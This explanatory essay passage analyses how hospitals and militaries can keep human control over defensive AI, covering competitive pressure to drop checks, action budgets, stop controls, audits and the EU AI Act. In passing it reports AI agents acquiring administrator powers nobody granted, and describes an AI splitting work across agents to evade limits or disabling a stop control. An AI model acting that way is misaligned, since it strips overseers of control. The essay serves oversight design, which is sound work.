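Even a check that pays for itself may not survive competition. Suppose two rivals, each defended by AI, are fighting over something worth 100. If both keep a human check or both drop it, each has an even chance of winning. A side that drops the check alone responds faster and wins 60 percent of the time, but loses an average of 5 because nobody catches its AI's harmful actions. Each side's average result is then:

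| | The rival keeps its check | The rival drops its check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own check | 50 | 40 |
| Drops its own check | 55 | 45 |

A side gains 5 by dropping the check, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and end up with 45, although both would prefer 50.

The result depends on the size of the handicap. If dropping the check raised the chance of winning by only 4 points, a side that dropped it alone would end up with 49 instead of 50, so neither side would have a reason to drop it. The sides abandon the check only if the handicap is larger than the harm the check prevents, as each side counts that harm. A side may not count all of it, because an AI that runs out of control may also hurt the rival or people outside the conflict. If a side bore only half of the 5 units of harm itself, a 4-point handicap would be enough to make it drop the check.

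Nobody seems to have measured how much human review handicaps either side in a real conflict. In the espionage campaign Anthropic detected in 2025, human review took somewhere between 1 and 14 percent of the time spent on a break-in. That is a modest handicap for an attacker, but a defender who must approve each response while an intruder spreads could face a far larger one.

The handicap from human review also tends to grow as machines get faster. Suppose a job takes 95 hours of machine work and 5 hours of human review. Skipping the review saves 5 percent of the time. If the machines become 100 times faster, their work takes just under an hour, but the review still takes five. A rival that skips the review would then finish in less than a sixth of the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already run into it. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the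 code the company adopts, and human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of its models, expects institutions to use only AI agents wherever agents beat people on speed or cost.

Developers can also drop a safeguard without deciding to take a risk, because its drawbacks are easier to see than its benefits when p is uncertain. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic made one version with exercises that taught the model to accept a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it, and another without them. Anthropic released the second version, which did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and which employees found much more usable. At the time, there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably made Mythos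 5 more misaligned.

### Paying for the check

A defender doesn't always have to match the attacker's speed. Closing off routes through the network beforehand, as Hutchins recommends, leaves fewer decisions to make during an attack, so being slower is less of a handicap. It is still a handicap, because some routes have to stay open.

A country with more resources than its rival can keep human review without falling behind if the work can be divided. With twice as many people and machines searching its software for flaws, it can have a person review every repair and still keep up with a rival that reviews none. But more computers don't shorten a fifteen-minute approval, and more reviewers help only if they can work on different decisions at the same time.

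The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested something similar on a global scale. According to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, while aligned systems stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from endangering the world. Barak doesn't think the current path leads there. His plan would require limiting the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to do that. The plan also assumes that people can tell which systems are aligned, so it still needs a reasonably high q even if aligned systems have more resources.

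An agreement that both sides keep the check could remove the handicap. In the example, a side that secretly breaks the agreement gains 5. If the penalty for being caught is 20, the agreement holds as long as the chance of being caught is above 25 percent.

That chance may be low. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply lets the least cautious developers catch up. A promise to keep people in the loop is probably even harder to verify, because a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner could remove the need for approval with a software update shortly before a war.

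Companies have made more progress than governments. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI leaders and researchers were asking governments and rivals to restrain the whole industry because they could not safely slow down alone. That month, leading companies promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. The work could produce better estimates of p, and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its access. An army would probably not give its enemy's inspectors the same access or let them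 discuss its limits publicly.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

An argument about how much authority people should eventually give up became public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers.

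Mills also cites earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, which is the competitive argument applied to war. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

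Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he said neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its story. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

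Amodei's distinction is useful, though a defending AI can cross the line gradually. Disconnecting one server is a task, but an AI that decides hundreds of times a day which wards lose their computers is also deciding how the hospital weighs treatment against security, unless someone has already settled that.

Other people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable rather than good. An employee of an AI company told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that he would prefer a different outcome but could see no other once superintelligence arrived. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover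 is unstable or worse, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

Competition does not inevitably remove human checks from the kind of defence considered here. The outcome depends on how large a handicap the check imposes, who bears the harm and how likely cheats are to be caught, all of which people can change. The pessimists have a stronger case when they say that the handicap will grow as machines get faster, and that no government has yet shown how to verify a rival's promise.

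Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), it tells the model to generally put this ahead of its other aims, including its own ethical judgement, during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic says this is because today's models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. In terms of the inequality, we don't know that p is low enough to do without people. This reason holds even if people aren't better at the work, but it would no longer apply if somebody showed that p was negligible.

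That would take a lot of evidence. In the example, even a reviewer who noticed everything would not be worth having if p were below 0.03 percent. To be 95 percent confident that p is that low, the hospital would need about 10,000 trials without a single harmful action. Self-driving cars can build up such a record because the roads they will drive on are much like the roads they have driven on. For an AI under attack, the trials would also have to include whatever situation the attacker creates. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

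## Keeping human authority without approving every action

The hospital can't prove in advance that its AI is trustworthy, and its analyst doesn't have time to check every action. But people can still control the AI by deciding beforehand what it may do, how much, and what happens when something goes wrong.

### Permission in advance

Pre-authorisation means a person approves a class of actions under set conditions before any attack. The hospital's head of security might let the AI cut any office laptop off from the network if the laptop uses a planted password. The permission might last a month. Deciding in advance gives the head of security time to ask the staff what these disconnections would disrupt.

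Similar limits appear in proposals for controlling weapons. DiNapoli compares four definitions of "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross's definition includes restrictions on a weapon's tasks, types of target, surroundings, operating time and movement. A commander could apply such restrictions by letting a battery fire automatically at ballistic missiles in one sector until dawn.

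Three of the four definitions also require that people can intervene while the weapon operates. DiNapoli considers this too narrow and contrary to what countries already do, since at least 30 use defensive systems with some autonomy. DiNapoli generally counts control as meaningful if a person can understand and shape what the system does. People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. The Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none when the weapon selects its targets.

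People can keep the power to intervene in even the fastest defence, though they can't stop every shot. Nobody has time to reconsider firing at a missile that is ten seconds away, but an officer can withdraw the battery's permission to fire before the next one arrives.

Nobody who writes rules in advance can foresee every situation. Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to include a British Tornado returning to base. At the hospital, a burst pipe might force a ward to move into the offices, where the AI would apply its rule for office laptops to the nurses' laptops. Expiry dates and rehearsals will catch some of these problems. The AI could also ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar, but it may not recognize one. KataGo predicted an almost certain win while it was playing into the trap. A cruder trigger for calling a human, such as five isolations in one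 area within ten minutes, would work even if whoever wrote the rule had not considered burst pipes and the AI detected nothing unusual.

### Acting first where people can undo it

A hospital can also let the AI take actions without asking when staff can easily reverse them. Suppose the AI isolates 30 laptops a week and 10 of those isolations are mistakes. If each mistake interrupts someone's work for 20 minutes, the hospital loses a little over three hours a week. Approving every isolation, at 15 minutes each, would take the analyst seven and a half hours a week. If intruders take an average of 30 minutes to spread, about 8 of the 20 real intruders would also spread before the analyst decided.

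Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article on cyber defence, treats quick reversal as what makes large-scale automation practical. Someone has to test that the reversal works. For example, withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update didn't repair many of the computers the update had already crashed.

Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects. If the AI takes a medication server offline, a patient may miss a dose before the server is restored. The AI therefore needs information about what each machine is for. Computer Weekly warns that automation without a clear picture of the network becomes "automated guesswork". For example, the AI might shut down a laptop that looks ordinary but runs a scanner in radiology.

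Many reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result. A ward with 12 computers can manage without one. If the AI isolates all 12, the nurses may be unable to see any prescriptions, even though a technician could easily reconnect each computer.

### A budget for automatic action

An action budget limits how much the AI may do before it needs human approval. The hospital might let it isolate ten computers an hour, and never more than a third of those on one ward. If a faulty update caused the AI to classify all 1,000 of the hospital's laptops as hostile, ten people would lose the use of their laptops before anyone investigated.

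A budget also limits the harm from an AI that works against its owners. In the earlier example of an untrustworthy AI, checking each action was worthwhile if the reviewer noticed more than 30 percent of the harmful ones. If a budget cut the possible harm to a tenth, checking each action would not be worthwhile even with a perfect reviewer. The AI might try to get around the limit by dividing the work among several agents, so separate software that the AI can't change should count their combined use against one budget.

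An attacker can deliberately use up the budget by making ten laptops behave suspiciously, then attack from an eleventh. Raising the limit would make the next faulty update more damaging. It is better to plan for the budget running out. The AI could then page the analyst and switch to a broader but gentler measure, such as blocking connections between departments while each ward keeps working.

Budgets don't help when even one action would do too much harm. A Patriot battery limited to one automatic shot would still have destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003.

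### Holding the situation while someone decides

A holding action limits the damage until a person decides what to do, as the five-second trading halt did in the flash crash. Suppose again that a doctor's account is downloading hundreds of patient records at two in the morning. The AI could slow the account to one record a minute while someone phones the doctor. If the account had been taking 20 a minute, an intruder would get 15 records during a fifteen-minute call instead of 300. A doctor preparing an emergency transfer could still open the patient's record.

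Temporary restrictions can last far too long if the analyst is busy. But if a restriction expires by itself, an intruder only has to wait, so it is safer to keep it in place and send the review request to a second person. An attacker may also trigger restrictions deliberately to disrupt the doctors' work. The hospital should therefore choose only restrictions that it could tolerate for an hour even if every alarm were false.

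Weapons offer fewer such measures because a ship can't partially intercept a missile. But if the target is a slow drone, an air-defense battery can keep tracking it while someone checks what it is.

### A stop control that an attacker can't use

Managers need a way to shut the AI down if they no longer trust it. Doing so can leave the hospital exposed, so someone has to decide beforehand which protections will stay on. A sensible fallback would keep existing blocks, prevent the AI from adding new ones, and leave a few simple rules running, such as isolating any office laptop that uses a planted password.

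An intruder might block the stop command, particularly if it travels over the network under attack. The AI might also be able to disable it. OpenAI's agents gained administrator powers that nobody had given them, so a stop control is unreliable if it depends on systems the AI can take over. The hospital could instead cancel all of the AI's access at once, using a separate connection and an account the AI cannot control.

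The intruder might prefer to press the stop button, or to persuade a tired manager to do it. Requiring two people to agree would make this harder but would also slow down a genuine emergency stop. If simple defences keep running as a fallback while the AI is stopped, an attacker gains much less from a false stop, so the hospital can let one person stop the AI but require two to restart it.

Even a perfect button needs someone who is willing to press it, as the late cease-fire on the Gettysburg showed.

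### Audits with the power to change the rules

Annett and Giordano want military AI systems to keep decision logs that people can audit, and to stop for human approval at defined levels of escalation. The hospital's log should record what the AI did, the evidence it used, the rule that allowed the action and the person who approved that rule.

Suppose the AI takes 5,000 automatic actions a month and 2 percent of them are wrong. An auditor who checks 150 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, the chance drops to 14 percent. Because random checks find common mistakes but often miss rare ones, someone should review every action that affected patient care. The auditor should also check some of the alarms the AI dismissed, since an intruder it ignored won't appear among its actions.

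Auditors need the authority to change the rules, and they have to change enough of them. Before restarting their tests, OpenAI's staff fixed only the flaws they knew about, and the agents soon found another. An auditor should be able to keep an automatic power switched off until someone can explain why it failed. But audits come too late to help the first victim, so they are better suited to small, frequent mistakes than to rare fatal ones.

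### One policy for the hospital

The hospital can combine these designs differently for each action. The limits below are examples, and a real hospital would have to set its own with the people who run its wards.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Time available | What the AI may do alone | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | Yes, in minutes | One person can't work for a while | Minutes | Isolate it at once, up to ten an hour | Review it within 30 minutes and reconnect it if the AI was wrong |
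| Reset a doctor's login | Mostly, once the doctor proves their identity | A doctor may lose access to records | Sometimes under five minutes | Slow the account down | Phone the doctor, then approve or refuse the reset |
| Cut off a clinical server | The connection, but not the harm to patients | Late or wrong treatment | Minutes, sometimes less | Block its connections to the internet and the offices | An analyst and a senior nurse decide whether to cut off the wards |
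| Strike back at the attacker | No | Damage to an innocent organisation, and possibly a crime | Hours or days, because blocking comes first | Nothing | Save the evidence and report the attack to the authorities |

People are out of the loop when the AI isolates the laptop, because that takes about a second. They are on the loop for how long it stays isolated, which is enough because most of the harm from a mistaken isolation builds up over time.

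The AI should not reset the doctor's login by itself, even though an intruder may need only a few minutes. If the intruder controls the doctor's email, they might receive the new password. Slowing the account gives the analyst time to call the doctor on a number from the hospital's directory.

Both the analyst and the nurse must approve cutting the wards off from the clinical server, because the analyst can judge the evidence of an attack and the nurse knows what the wards can do without for an hour. If neither answers within ten minutes, the other connections stay blocked and the request goes to the next people on the list. A flood of false requests therefore can't make the AI disconnect the wards or reopen the server to the internet. However, an intruder already on a ward computer can still reach the server while people decide.

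As one exception, the hospital could let the AI disconnect the server completely, without asking, if someone starts encrypting decoy files on it. At that point the wards are about to lose the server anyway, and disconnecting it quickly may save the backups. An intruder would gain little by triggering this rule on purpose, because anyone who can change files on the server can probably do worse to it directly.

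A person's approval isn't enough to make striking back acceptable. The attacking computer may belong to another victim. Retaliation against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, could have hit the Modal customer whose entry point they were using. In many countries, it is also a crime for the victim of an attack to break into someone else's computer. The hospital should not give the AI the tools or permissions to strike back.

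### Blame without control

Under this policy the analyst approves only a few of the actions, but the hospital may still blame the analyst for all of them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the system.

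At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters. One of those filters clogged and set off the accident.

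The automatic system was right to start the pumps, which makes this an awkward case for anyone who wants people to be able to override machines. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to an explanation that leaves out the people who designed the controls and neglected the maintenance.

According to *Humans in the Loop*, a person can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Someone held responsible without these is a "liability sponge", a term Elish coined with Tim Hwang. An analyst who has 30 seconds for each of 960 alerts would have too little time to be fairly held responsible. Yet American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots.

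Crootof, Kaminski and Price also describe a "stand-in" role, in which a person's presence merely shows that somebody has done something about the risk. They argue more broadly that the law should match a person's working conditions to the job it gives them. Someone who is there to slow the system down needs little more than a required pause, while someone who has to take over when it fails needs a working control and regular practice.

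Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and related documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. Green argues that the policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security when they adopt faulty systems, and let them shift the blame to junior staff.

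Green would instead make institutions responsible before they use an algorithm. An agency would have to justify the system in writing and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. Green's criticism is about human judgement at the moment of a decision, such as when a judge follows or rejects a risk score, so it doesn't apply to stop controls or later audits.

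Applying this proposal to a hospital under attack raises two problems. First, if the hospital published its limits, an intruder would learn how many laptops to give up before the AI needed human approval. An outside reviewer could instead examine the details in confidence while the public saw only the general rules. Second, waiting for good evidence does more harm here, because a hospital without a defending AI may suffer break-ins that the AI would have stopped. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable for the approval steps, which the hospital can test with staged attacks.

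The Cipher Brief supports autonomy far more strongly but takes a similar view of responsibility. If operators can't really check a decision, more of the responsibility belongs to developers, testers and the commanders who set the system's powers. An organisation should then slow or narrow the system until people can review its decisions, or admit that the system is autonomous and design its controls accordingly.

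At the hospital, the head of security could answer for the isolation rules, the medical director for the limits on clinical systems, and the supplier for faults it should have found. The analyst would answer only for decisions that met the four conditions. With so many people named in the policy, nobody may feel responsible for the result. Naming one person for each rule, with the power to suspend it, would reduce that risk.

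### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, and to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

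Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a system with a human on the loop can comply. But for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, it normally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the amended *Article 113* postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision.

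Enforcing them will be difficult too. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law focuses on AI providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. An on-screen warning may make the hospital's analyst aware of automation bias, but it won't give them more time for each alert.

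The Act also doesn't cover most of the defences considered here. It exempts AI designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the hospital's AI either. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components that count as high-risk. The sectors it lists don't include healthcare.

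The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI that watches an electricity company's network for intruders as an example of a system that is not high-risk. That AI only alerts staff and has no connection to the grid's controls. An AI that can disconnect a medication server has much more direct power over people's safety, but the exclusion from the high-risk category depends on a system's purpose, not its power. A hospital that wants a reliable stop control and usable logs will therefore probably have to require them in its contract with the supplier.
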